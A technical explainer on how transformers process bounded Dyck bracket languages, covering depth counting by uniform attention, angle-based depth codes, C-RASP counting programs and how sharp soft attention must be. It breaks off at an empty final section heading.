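# How transformers match brackets: depth tracking and stack-like attention in bounded Dyck languages

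## Bracket languages, nesting depth and attention

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings that can be made from given types of brackets. With round and square brackets, `[()]` is in the language, but `([)]` is not, because the round pair closes while the square bracket inside it is still open. Computer scientists use these languages to study nesting in isolation because the strings have no meaning and only one rule applies to them. Following that rule still requires remembering brackets that may have opened much earlier in the string.

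The transformer, the neural network behind today's large language models, has no built-in memory of that kind. It relates the positions in a string to one another through an operation called attention, which processes all positions in parallel. Theorists have nonetheless constructed transformers with hand-set weights that handle nested brackets, and experimenters have trained small transformers on the same strings and searched them for a similar mechanism. Much of this work uses the depth of nesting and one elementary fact about it.

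### Stacks and depth

A string over k types of bracket belongs to the language Dyck-k if and only if it is empty or consists of an open bracket, a Dyck-k string, the close bracket of the same type and another Dyck-k string, in that order. Linguists care about Dyck-k because they have long modelled syntax with context-free languages, all of which can be built from Dyck languages. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that one can obtain any context-free language from some Dyck-k by filtering its strings with a finite-state rule and relabelling the symbols, as Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) recall in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*.

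A machine can check whether the brackets in a string match by reading it from left to right with a stack, a list that changes only at one end, called the top. It puts each open bracket on top of the stack. At each close bracket, it removes the top bracket and compares the two types, rejecting the string if they differ or if the stack was already empty. The string is correct if the stack is empty at the end. On `[()]`, the machine stacks `[` and then `(`, removes `(` when it reads `)`, and removes `[` when it reads `]`. It rejects `([)]` because `[` is on top when it reads `)`. The top of the stack is the most recent unmatched open bracket, and its type determines which close bracket may come next.

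The depth at position i, written d_i, is the number of open brackets minus the number of close brackets up to and including i. For a correct string, or the beginning of one, this is the height of the stack. Take the prefix `([]{()` with k = 3:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Stack afterwards | `(` | `([` | `(` | `({` | `({(` | `({` |
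| Position of the top | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

After position 6, the `{` at position 4 is at the top of the stack, and `})` would complete the string. A close bracket's depth is one lower than that of its matching open bracket, as with the pair at positions 5 and 6.

In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) introduced Dyck-(k,D), the set of Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds D. They write m instead of D. The completed example `([]{()})` belongs to Dyck-(3,3) because its depth peaks at 3. The string `([{()}])` is correctly nested but reaches depth 4, so it belongs to Dyck-3 but not to Dyck-(3,3).

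The stack can grow without limit when depth is unbounded, but a maximum depth of D allows only finitely many stacks. A finite-state machine then suffices, with one state for each possible list of unclosed brackets. For k = 3 and D = 3 there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 such lists, and a machine that checks strings needs one more state for those that have already failed. Hewitt and colleagues give the count as k^(D+1) − 1, which is exact for two bracket types and too high for more. They studied recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size. If each of h units stores p bits, the network can be in at most 2^(hp) different states, so no such network can handle Dyck-k at every depth, however well it is trained. Matching brackets can still be far apart when the maximum depth is low. In `([][][]...[])` the depth never exceeds 2, but the two round brackets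 may be thousands of positions apart.

### How deep nesting goes in natural language

People usually defend the depth limit by noting that human sentences have one too. The limit shows up in centre-embedding, where one clause sits inside another, with parts of the outer clause on both sides. Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG*, illustrate the difficulty with the sentence "The cart the horse the man bought pulled broke". Just before "man", a left-to-right parser holds three unfinished fragments: "the cart" and "the horse", each missing a relative clause, and "the", missing a noun. The verbs then close the fragments in reverse order, like brackets.

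Corpus counts suggest that writers seldom go further. In *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, Karlsson (2007) analysed 119 genuine multiple centre-embeddings from seven European languages. The maximum in writing was three degrees, and multiple embedding was practically absent in speech. He also found no case of two object relatives nested in one another, which is the form of the cart sentence. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016) reports that, across treebanks of many languages, a parser stack of depth three, enough for two degrees of embedding, covers 99% of word positions in most languages. Stack depth is one more than the degree of embedding because the main clause also occupies the stack, so the familiar "three levels" corresponds to a D of three or four.

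It is less clear that the ceiling reflects anything special about grammar. In *Strahler Number of Natural Language Sentences in Comparison with Random Trees*, Tanaka-Ishii and Tanaka (2023) computed a lower limit on the stack space a sentence tree needs when the parser can process its parts in whichever order needs the least space. They also found values of 3 or 4, but these values grow logarithmically with sentence length and are almost the same for random trees of the same size. This suggests that the apparent limit is partly due to sentences being short, although their measure differs from centre-embedding depth because a listener cannot choose the order of the words. Small values of D are still realistic for ordinary text, which is enough for the study of Dyck-(k,D).

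### Recognition and generation

Researchers use "processing" a bracket language in two senses. In recognition, a network reads a whole string and decides whether it belongs to the language. In generation, it reads a prefix and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a way that distinguishes legal continuations from illegal ones.

Under the second notion, a model generates a language if there is a fixed threshold ε > 0 such that the strings in the language are exactly those in which every token has probability at least ε, given the tokens before it. Hewitt and colleagues set this criterion, and Yao and colleagues adopted it. A threshold is needed because the softmax function at the end of a language model gives every token some positive probability. It applies to each token because the probability of a whole string shrinks towards zero as strings grow.

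After the prefix `([]{()`, with D = 3, the four legal tokens are the three open brackets and `}`. The illegal ones are `)`, `]` and the token that ends the string. A model that gives each legal token 0.24 and spreads the remaining 0.04 over the illegal ones passes here with ε = 0.1. Since k + 1 tokens can be legal at once, no threshold above 1/(k + 1), here 0.25, can work. One position earlier, the depth is already at the limit of 3, so no bracket can open and `)` is the only legal token. At depth 0, no close bracket is legal, and the string may end or open a new bracket. At most one type of close bracket is legal at any point, as Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) observe in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, and finding that type is the hard part of the task.

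Yao and colleagues built one network for recognition, which cancels matched pairs, and another for generation, which computes depth, and they note that each can be adapted to the other task. Experiments mostly train networks to predict the next token, and usually measure less than the formal criterion requires. Yao and colleagues report accuracy on close brackets, and Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, report it for close brackets at least ten positions away from their partners. A model can score well on these measures and still assign too much probability to a fourth open bracket at depth 3, so high accuracy does not show that the model generates the language as the theorems define generation.

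### From depth to the top of the stack

A transformer that has computed the depth at every position can find the top of the stack without keeping a stack. If the depth d_i after position i is at least 1, the top of the stack is the nearest open bracket at a position j ≤ i with d_j = d_i. Yao and colleagues build their generator on this rule.

To prove the rule, let t be the position of the bracket on top of the stack after position i. When this bracket was pushed, the stack held d_t brackets, including it. Those beneath it are still there after i, because a stack cannot remove a lower bracket before a higher one, and the bracket at t has not been removed. Nothing is above it after i, so the stack has the same height at both positions, and d_t = d_i.

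Suppose another open bracket is at position s, after t and no later than i. It was pushed onto the stack while the bracket at t was still there, so its depth d_s is at least d_t + 1, which is greater than d_i. The bracket at t is therefore the nearest open bracket with depth d_i.

The running example shows why "nearest" is necessary. At position 6 the depth is 2, and two open brackets have depth 2, the `[` at position 2, which is already matched, and the `{` at position 4. A network that matched on depth alone could not distinguish them, and if it averaged over the tie it would retrieve an equal mixture of `[` and `{`. The word "open" is also necessary, because the nearest position of depth 2 is position 6 itself, which holds a close bracket.

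When the depth is 0, the stack is empty and no open bracket qualifies. Yao and colleagues place a special start token before the string and treat it as an open bracket, so the search always finds a match.

Checking a close bracket that has already arrived requires a slightly different rule. The partner of a close bracket at position i is the bracket that was on top of the stack just before it, which is the nearest earlier open bracket j with d_j = d_(i-1). For the `]` at position 3, d_2 = 2, so the partner is the `[` at position 2. Searching for d_3 = 1 instead would lead to the `(` at position 1, which is on top of the stack after the `]`. If the next token, at position 7, were `]`, searching for d_6 = 2 would lead to the `{` at position 4 and expose the mismatch. The search still leads to the right position when the type is wrong because the proof above doesn't depend on bracket types.

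Descriptions of experiments do not always distinguish the two rules. Sharma and colleagues define the top of the stack as the most recently opened unclosed bracket, but they also say that a close bracket attends to its matching opener. These two targets are the same if the attending position is just before the close bracket, but different if it is the close bracket itself.

### What attention computes

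A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position's vector separately. In the usual design, each block adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms into transformer weights, describes the residual stream as a row of storage cells. For example, a hand-built network may keep the bracket type in some cells and use the first layer to write the depth into others, where the second layer can read it.

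In an attention block every position i computes three vectors from its residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query describes what the position is looking for, the key what it offers to others, and the value what it passes on. The score s_ij is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by the square root of the vectors' length in coordinates. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

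a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

The output at i is the sum of all values, each multiplied by its weight. One such set of queries, keys and values is an attention head, and a layer may have several. Under a causal mask, the sum runs only over positions l up to and including i. Next-token prediction requires this mask because attention could otherwise use the token being predicted. A position can still attend to itself, and it must do so when it holds an open bracket, because that bracket is then the top of the stack.

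The way scores become weights strongly affects what is easy to prove. *Soft attention*, which trained networks use, is the softmax just given. *Hard attention* puts all the weight on the single highest-scoring position and copies its value exactly. Theorists like it because it works like a table lookup. *Uniform attention* gives every visible position the same weight. Soft attention becomes uniform when all scores are equal, for instance when the query and key weights are zero. Under a causal mask, uniform attention outputs the average of the values so far.

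Soft attention can come close to hard attention if the highest score leads the others by enough. Suppose position 6 of the example attends to the six visible positions, and every score except position 4's is zero. If position 4 also scores 0, its weight is 1/6. A score of 1 raises the weight to about 0.35, and a score of 5 raises it to about 0.97. With a thousand visible positions, the same lead of 5 yields a weight of only about 0.13, because the many small weights add up. Yang and colleagues state the general bound: with n positions and a lead of at least γ, the soft and hard weights differ in total by at most 2n·exp(−γ). To keep the lookup reliable, the lead therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the length, which directly affects how a fixed, trained network behaves on longer strings.

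Attention by itself does not depend on token order. Without a mask or position code, the final `]` receives the same input in `[()]` as in `([)]`, because both strings contain the same four brackets. Transformers therefore add a position code to each token. Sharma and colleagues use learned codes, one vector for each position, whereas Yao and colleagues propose the single number i/n, where n is the length of the string. This number rises steadily from left to right, making it easy to favour the later of two positions and so to express "nearest". Even without a position code, the causal mask provides some information about order, because later positions can attend to more tokens.

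Most transformers also apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by the entries' standard deviation. Designers introduced it to speed up training, but hand-built networks can use it to remove an unwanted factor from a computed depth, such as the 1/i in d_i/i. This works because multiplying the input vector by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero.

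## Proofs: computing depth by averaging over the prefix

The rule for finding the top of the stack assumes that every position already holds its depth. A recurrent network could compute depth by updating a running total at each bracket. A transformer carries no such total, but one attention head can compute the depths of all prefixes in parallel, each divided by the length of its prefix. Most of the effort in the proofs is spent removing that divisor or making it harmless.

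### The counting head

The head uses uniform attention under the causal mask, so position i gives a weight of 1/i to each of the first i positions. Let the value v_j be +1 if position j holds an open bracket and −1 if it holds a close bracket, whatever the type. The head's output at position i is

(1/i) · (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_i) = d_i / i

because the values up to position i add up to the depth. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, used equal attention weights to count brackets in this way, and Yao and colleagues made such a head the first layer of their generator.

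The result is exact at every length, whereas a soft-attention lookup of a single position is only approximate. Hard attention cannot do the averaging. The head needs no position code, but it needs the mask, because without it every position would receive the same average over the whole string.

On the running example, the head produces these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
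| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` |
| Value | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Output of the head | 1/1 | 2/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 3/5 | 2/6 |

Depth 2 gives outputs of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at different positions. Different depths can also give the same output. Depth 1 at position 3 and depth 2 at position 6 both give 1/3, while depth 1 at position 1 and depth 2 at position 2 both give 1. If the next layer matched positions with equal outputs, position 6 would attend to the `]` at position 3 and not to the `{` at position 4.

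### Removing the denominator

A network that has both d_i/i and 1/i has enough information to recover the depth, which is the first divided by the second. It can get 1/i from a position code or from another uniform head. In that head, the start token has the value 1 and every bracket has the value 0. The average at position i is then 1/(i+1), because the start token adds one position to the prefix. If the start token has the value 0 in the counting head, that head outputs d_i/(i+1), which has the same denominator. Only one token can have the value 1 in the head that produces 1/(i+1). In one appendix, Yao and colleagues give every position the value 1 and state the output as 1/i, but the average of those values is 1. We write the common denominator as i in the rest of this section.

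The network still has to divide one number by the other. A feed-forward block cannot do this exactly, because it consists of linear maps with a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Layer normalisation can, and Yao and colleagues use it in a lemma that turns the pair (d_i/i, 1/i) into a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), with

θ(d) = arctan( d / (D + 2 − d) )

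The lemma proceeds in five steps:

1. A linear map computes a = d_i/i and b = (D+2)·(1/i) − d_i/i, which equals (D+2−d_i)/i. It writes the four entries −a, −b, a and b and sets everything else in the vector to zero.
2. Layer normalisation acts on this vector. The mean is already zero because the entries cancel in pairs, so the only effect is to divide by the standard deviation, which is proportional to √(a² + b²). Up to a constant, the last two entries become a/√(a² + b²) = sin θ and b/√(a² + b²) = cos θ.
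3. A ReLU deletes the two negative copies.
4. The residual connection brings back the bracket type, the open-or-close bit and the position code, which the first step had set to zero.
5. A further feed-forward layer rescales the sine and cosine and moves them to their final cells.

The second step cancels the divisor because a and b are both divided by it. With D = 3, the pairs (a, b) at positions 2, 4 and 6 of the example are (1, 3/2), (1/2, 3/4) and (1/3, 1/2). All three have the ratio 2/3, so they lie on the same ray from the origin and normalisation moves them to the same point. At position 3, a is also 1/3 but b is 4/3, so the pair lies on a different ray. This separates position 3 from position 6, which has the same plain average.

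In practice, most current transformers normalise the entire residual stream before each block, so the bracket type and position code would affect the scaling. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a small change to the standard architecture, adding a linear map that masks out unrelated entries before the normalisation. The lemma ignores the small constant that real layer normalisation adds to the variance. The entries shrink as 1/i, so this constant eventually dominates. If it is 0.00001 and the vector has only these four entries, the code for depth 2 at position 1,000 has the right direction but only about 63% of its proper length. Multiplying the entries by a large number beforehand delays the problem to longer strings.

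### Why a circle is a better key than a number

Depth is turned into an angle before the next layer uses it because attention scores are dot products, and a product of two numbers does not measure whether they are equal. Suppose position 6, at depth 2, uses its depth as a query and every position uses its depth as a key. The six scores are 2, 4, 2, 4, 6 and 4, so position 5 scores highest because it is the deepest. Changing the query does not help, because for any fixed query the score rises steadily with the key's depth, falls steadily or stays constant, so an intermediate depth can never have the unique highest score.

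Points on a circle all have the same length, and the dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them:

(cos θ_i, sin θ_i) · (cos θ_j, sin θ_j) = cos(θ_i − θ_j)

This equals 1 when the depths agree and is smaller otherwise. For D = 3, the code takes these values:

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tan θ | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/2 | 4 |
| θ | 0° | 14.0° | 33.7° | 56.3° | 76.0° |
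| cos θ | 1 | 0.970 | 0.832 | 0.555 | 0.243 |
| sin θ | 0 | 0.243 | 0.555 | 0.832 | 0.970 |

Yao and colleagues state that the dot product for two different depths is always less than 1 − 1/(10D²). For D = 3, this bound is 1 − 1/90, or about 0.989. The closest two depths are 0 and 1, whose dot product is 0.970. This leaves a gap of 0.030 below 1, almost three times the stated gap of 0.011. Depths 0 and 1 are the closest for every D, with a gap of roughly 1/(2(D+1)²). The bound therefore holds generally, but only narrowly at D = 1, where the gap is 0.106 and the required minimum is 0.1.

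The term D + 2 − d keeps the angles apart. Yang and colleagues describe a simpler code for looking up positions, which normalises the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and so gives x the angle arctan x. It needs no maximum, but the angles for large numbers are all close to 90°. Applied to depth, it would give depths 3 and 4 a dot product of 0.997, ten times closer to 1 than that of the nearest pair in the table. Yao and colleagues' code spreads the permitted depths over the whole quarter circle. The gap between 1 and the dot product of neighbouring depths still shrinks with the square of D, so their second layer multiplies the dot product by 20D² when it uses the code to find a bracket.

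Another solution is to give each key two coordinates, d_j and d_j². The score 2·d_i·d_j − d_j² is greatest when d_j = d_i. Yang and colleagues also present this method for looking up positions, where a position code can supply the squares. For depth, the network would have to remove the denominator and then compute the square, so layer normalisation takes fewer steps.

### Depths outside the permitted range

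At depth D + 1 the angle is still distinct (76.0° in the example). At D + 2, b is zero and the angle is 90°. Beyond that b is negative, so the ReLU in the third step sets the cosine to zero, and every greater depth gives the same direction as D + 2. If a prefix has more close brackets than open ones, the ReLU sets the sine to zero instead, and the position looks as if its depth were 0.

This isn't a problem for generation, because a string fails the criterion as soon as one of its tokens has too low a probability, whatever the network computes after an illegal bracket. The generator only has to detect when it has reached depth D, by comparing the current code with the code for D, and then stop predicting open brackets.

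A recogniser reads strings that may contain errors, so it must distinguish a negative depth from an empty stack. Yao and colleagues therefore clip the depth before computing the angle. They add 1, replace any negative result with 0 and replace any result above D + 2 with D + 2. A feed-forward block can do this with three ReLUs, using quantities divided by i. Legal depths from 0 to D become the numbers 1 to D + 1. Every negative depth becomes 0, with an angle of 0°, and every excessive depth becomes D + 2, with an angle of 90°. A position is in error exactly when the sine of its angle is 0 or 1. With D = 3, the prefix `([{(` has depth 4, which becomes 5 and gives an angle of 90°.

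The same method extends to Dyck-k if the network also receives the length n. The depth of a string of length n cannot exceed n, so Yao and colleagues replace D with n in the formula for the angle, giving arctan(d/(n + 2 − d)). The first step of the lemma now needs n/i in addition to d_i/i and 1/i. A uniform head can supply n/i if the start token carries the value n. During generation the final length is unknown, so n must be a maximum chosen in advance.

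This construction needs more numerical precision, because the guaranteed gap between codes falls from 1/(10D²), which is fixed once D is fixed, to 1/(10n²). At n = 10,000, the dot product for depths 0 and 1 is only about 5 × 10⁻⁹ below 1, while neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding would erase the difference. The theorem allows the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of n, which is enough in theory, but Yao and colleagues caution that training may not find this version. The construction also relies on layer normalisation to magnify small differences by a factor that can grow in proportion to n, which is why the limits Hahn proved for soft attention don't apply to it.

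### Dyck-1 needs only signs

With one type of bracket, the network never has to retrieve a type, and the divisor does not matter. A string is in Dyck-1 if and only if no prefix has negative depth and the whole string has depth 0. Dividing a depth by a positive number does not change its sign or whether it is zero, so the network can instead test that no prefix average is negative and that the final average is zero.

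Yang and colleagues turn this test into a two-layer transformer without layer normalisation, following Bhattamishra and colleagues. The first attention layer computes d_i/i, and the feed-forward block after it computes an error signal

E_i = ReLU(−d_i/i)

which is positive where the close brackets outnumber the open ones and zero elsewhere. The second attention layer averages these signals over the prefix. Since they cannot be negative, they cannot cancel, and the average t_n at the last position is zero only if no prefix was in error. The string is valid if t_n = 0 and d_n/n = 0.

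The string `())(()` has depths 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 0. The final average is zero because there are three brackets of each kind, so it doesn't reveal the negative depth at position 3. The average at that position is −1/3, so E_3 = 1/3, and the second layer detects the error because t_6 = (1/3)/6 = 1/18 is above zero.

Turning these two numbers into one yes-or-no output is hard. A ReLU block computes a continuous function, so its output must rise from 0 to 1 over some interval instead of jumping as the input leaves zero. The answer is reliable only if no input falls inside that interval, but nonzero inputs can get closer to zero as strings grow. A nonzero final average can be as small as 1/n, and a nonzero t_n as small as 1/n², because the second layer averages a signal that the first has already divided. In a string of length 1,000 whose only negative prefix ends at position 999, t_n is about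 one millionth.

Yang and colleagues therefore use an interval of width 1/n to test the final depth and one of width 1/n² to test for errors. The weights then depend on the length, so the designer must fix a maximum length in advance. If the weights are the same for all lengths, the transformer in this construction still does all the counting, but an external check has to determine whether the two numbers are zero.

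### Counting programs in C-RASP

Layer normalisation can also solve the zero test. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs translate exactly into soft-attention transformers with a causal mask, for inputs of any length. Each line of a program computes a truth value or a whole number at every position i. Lines can add, subtract and compare numbers or combine truth values, but the only operation that moves information between positions is counting how many positions up to and including i satisfy some condition. This operation translates into a uniform averaging head, which returns the fraction of those positions that satisfy the condition (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*).

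Yang and Chiang's program for Dyck-1 has seven lines. The table runs it on `())(()`, with simplified names for the lines:

| Line | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O: open brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C: close brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| V: is O less than C? | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| N: positions so far where V holds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
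| M: is N zero? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| B: are O and C equal? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Result: do M and B both hold? | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The answer for the string is the result at the last position. The "yes" at position 2 is also correct, because the prefix `()` is in Dyck-1. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) includes the same program as an example, and *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) writes the test as four rules.

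The program counts brackets, then uses those counts to count violations. Yang and Chiang prove that a transformer needs no more blocks than there are nested levels of counting, so two blocks are enough, as in Yang and colleagues' construction. Their translation uses no positional encoding. It stores a count C(i) as C(i)/(i+1), where the extra 1 comes from the start token, and stores the negative of this value beside it so that the mean is always zero.

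To compare two counts, the network subtracts one from the other and determines the sign of the result, which may be tiny. The difference is a whole number, so adding one half leaves it at least one half away from zero. The network stores this value divided by i+1, so the stored value is at least 1/(2(i+1)) in size. A feed-forward block can clip every entry to exactly that size while preserving its sign, because the start token makes 1/(i+1) available at each position. Layer normalisation then scales the entries to +1 or −1. One set of weights works at every length, provided that the small constant in the normalisation is zero and the numbers are precise enough. The clipping preserves truth values but can overwrite stored counts.

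Only the mask provides information about the order of the brackets. Yang and Chiang show this by proving that an earlier counting logic, FOC[+;MOD], cannot define Dyck-1. For any formula in that logic, there is a distance M such that swapping two symbols M positions apart never changes whether the formula accepts the string. In a string of M open brackets followed by M close brackets, swapping the symbols at positions 1 and M + 1 puts a close bracket at the front. The formula must accept both strings or reject both, although only the original is valid. Counting over prefixes distinguishes them at the first position.

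A few more lines turn the recogniser into a generator. An open bracket is always legal before the end of the string, a close bracket is legal if O is greater than C, and the string may end if the result line holds. Yang and Chiang give all legal tokens the same maximum score. With one bracket type, the program can cap the depth at D just as easily, by treating O − C > D as another violation. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives a C-RASP program for Dyck-(1,4) that also has just two levels of counting. The number of levels does not have to grow with the maximum depth.

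When there are several bracket types, counting each type separately is not enough to recognise Dyck-k. The string `([)]` is wrongly nested, but neither the round nor the square bracket count ever goes negative, and both end at zero. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that transformers can recognise Shuffle-Dyck languages, which allow different types to cross like this and only require each type to balance on its own. With r-bit numbers, their construction works for lengths exponential in r.

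Yang and Chiang suspect, but do not prove, that no C-RASP program can recognise Dyck-2. They do prove that C-RASP can simulate any causally masked soft-attention transformer with fixed precision and no position code. If their suspicion is right, no transformer of that kind can recognise Dyck-2 either. Altabaa and colleagues point out that C-RASP's heads always average uniformly, so they cannot choose where to attend based on what the positions contain. Comparing a close bracket with the type on top of the stack requires such a choice, which Yao and colleagues' second layer makes using the depth code.

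## Proofs: finding the nearest unmatched open bracket and checking its type

The first layer leaves a depth code at every position. In Yao and colleagues' generator, a second-layer attention head uses this code to find the nearest unmatched open bracket and copy its type. A feed-forward block then turns the copied type into scores for the next token.

### The score of each position

After the first layer, position j holds a code for its bracket type, an openness bit o_j, the position number j/n and the two coordinates of its depth code. The openness bit is 1 for an open bracket or the start token and 0 for a close bracket. The key at j consists of the depth code, j/n and o_j. The query at i consists of the depth code multiplied by 20D², followed by the numbers 1 and 2. Their dot product is

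s_ij = 20D² · cos(θ_i − θ_j) + j/n + 2·o_j

The depth term equals 20D² when the two depths agree. When they differ, the cosine is below 1 − 1/(10D²), so the position loses more than 2 points, which outweighs the 2 points it gains if it is an open bracket. Since j/n adds at most 1, every position at the wrong depth scores less than 20D² + 1. At the right depth, a close bracket scores at most 20D² + 1, while an open bracket scores more than 20D² + 2. The latest open bracket at the right depth therefore scores highest, because j/n increases with j.

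For the last position of the running example `([]{()`, with D = 3 and n = 6, the depth is 2 and 20D² is 180. The scores are:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Depth term | 169.51 | 180 | 169.51 | 180 | 166.15 | 180 |
| Position term | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Openness term | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
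| Score | 171.68 | 182.33 | 170.01 | 182.67 | 168.99 | 181.00 |
| Softmax weight | 0% | 38% | 0% | 52% | 0% | 10% |

Position 4 correctly gets the highest score. Without the depth term, the `(` at position 5 would score highest, because it is the latest open bracket, even though it has already been closed. Without the position term, positions 2 and 4 would tie at 182. Without the openness term, position 6 would outscore position 4, 181 to 180.67.

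The start token, at depth 0, would score about 152 here, too low to matter. Yao and colleagues leave out the usual division by the square root of the number of coordinates in the vectors. With four coordinates, this division would halve every score without changing the order.

### How sharp soft attention has to be

Hard attention would copy position 4 exactly, whereas an ordinary softmax gives it only about 52% of the weight, as the last row of the table shows. Yao and colleagues describe the whole network as a soft-attention network in the theorem, but they call the depth-matching head a hard-attention head in the proof.

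The head then copies a mixture of types. If the type codes are 01 for round brackets, 10 for square and 11 for curly, the head returns about (0.90, 0.62) instead of (1, 1). Rounding each entry to 0 or 1 still gives the right code, as it always does when the top of the stack has more than half the weight. But the margin is small, and it disappears when n is larger. For a generator with a maximum length of n = 100, the scores of positions 2 and 4 differ by only 0.02, and their weights are 46% and 47%, so neither has more than half.

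The designer can fix this by multiplying all scores by a sharpness factor η, which can be part of the query weights. In the example with n = 6, η = 14 raises the weight of position 4 to 99%. The factor needed for longer strings depends on how close two open brackets of the same depth can be. The depth returns to the same value only after equally many open and close brackets, so these two brackets are at least two positions apart, as in `()(`, and their scores differ by at least 2/n before the multiplication.

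The worst case is a string such as `()()()...(`, which has an open bracket of the right depth at every second position. Compared with the latest one, the earlier ones have weights of r, r², r³ and so on, where

r = exp(−2η/n)

These weights, including the 1 for the latest open bracket, add up to less than 1/(1 − r), so that bracket's share is at least 1 − r. The other positions' scores are more than 1 lower before multiplication by η, so they hardly matter once η is large. With n = 1,000 and η = 1, the latest of 500 open brackets gets 0.3% of the weight. Raising this to 99% requires an η of about 2,300.

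For a fixed error, η therefore has to grow in proportion to n. The additional logarithm appears when the error has to shrink as strings get longer. To store attention weights with limited precision, Yao and colleagues round each one to the nearest multiple of 1/(Cn), where C is a large constant. Rounding removes the nearest rival only if its weight is below 1/(2Cn), which requires

η ≥ (n/2) · ln(2Cn), approximately

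This grows as n log n and is about 5,000 for n = 1,000 and C = 10. For their (D+1)-layer network, which cancels matched pairs, Yao and colleagues give the order n log(nD) without deriving it. They state no such requirement for the two-layer network, but its candidates are separated by similarly small differences in position. Yang and colleagues' general bound on the difference between soft and hard attention gives n log n even for a fixed error, because it treats every competing position as if it were as close as the nearest one.

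The variant for Dyck-k, which has no depth limit, needs much sharper attention. Its depth codes can differ by as little as the order of 1/n², so Yao and colleagues reduce the position term to j/n³ to keep a recent bracket at the wrong depth from scoring higher than an older one at the right depth. The scores of two brackets at the right depth may then differ by only 2/n³, and the same calculation gives a sharpness of the order of n³ log n.

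### From the retrieved type to the next token

Once the head has copied the type, the feed-forward block determines whether an open bracket may follow and which close bracket, if any, is legal. It outputs a type code z, the complement of z (z with every bit flipped), and a bit u that is 1 if an open bracket is allowed.

The bit u is 0 either when the depth has reached D or when the depth equals n − i, the number of positions left, since every remaining position must then hold a close bracket. With a maximum length of 8, for example, the prefix `([]{()` has two unmatched open brackets and two positions left, so it can only end with `})`. With a larger maximum, another bracket may open.

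The block tests whether the depth equals a given value by applying ReLUs to the sines from the depth codes. As in the zero test for Dyck-1, this requires a gap between the values it must distinguish. For D = 3, the sines of different depths are at least 0.138 apart, which is enough. In general, the smallest gap is on the order of 1/D².

The code z is a copy of the retrieved type, except at depth 0, where the block sets it to all zeros. A final matrix compares z with the code of every close bracket. Each matching bit adds one point, so with two-bit codes only the right close bracket scores 2. The matrix gives every open bracket a score of 2u. After `([]{()`, with a maximum length above 8, u = 1 and z = 11:

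| Next token | `(`, `[` or `{` | `)` | `]` | `}` | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | none | 01 | 10 | 11 | 00 |
| Score | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The four legal tokens score 2 and the others at most 1. The printed matrix has rows only for the 2k brackets, but Yao and colleagues say in the main text that the end token is legal when the head retrieves the start token. Giving the end token the code 00 resolves this mismatch. At depth 0, z is 00, so the end token scores 2 and no close bracket does. No bracket type can then use 00, so if k is a power of two, the codes need one bit more than the printed ⌈log k⌉. The length of the vectors still grows only with log k.

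A softmax over these scores gives each legal token 20.5%, `)` and `]` 7.6% each and the end token 2.8%. Multiplying the scores by 5 first raises each legal token to 24.9% and lowers each illegal token to less than 0.2%. Any multiplier above ln(2k + 1) satisfies the generation criterion. There are 2k + 1 tokens and none scores higher than a legal one, so each legal token has a probability of at least 1/(2k + 1). An illegal token scores at least one point lower before the multiplication, so its probability after it is below 1/(2k + 1).

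### Checking a close bracket that has already arrived

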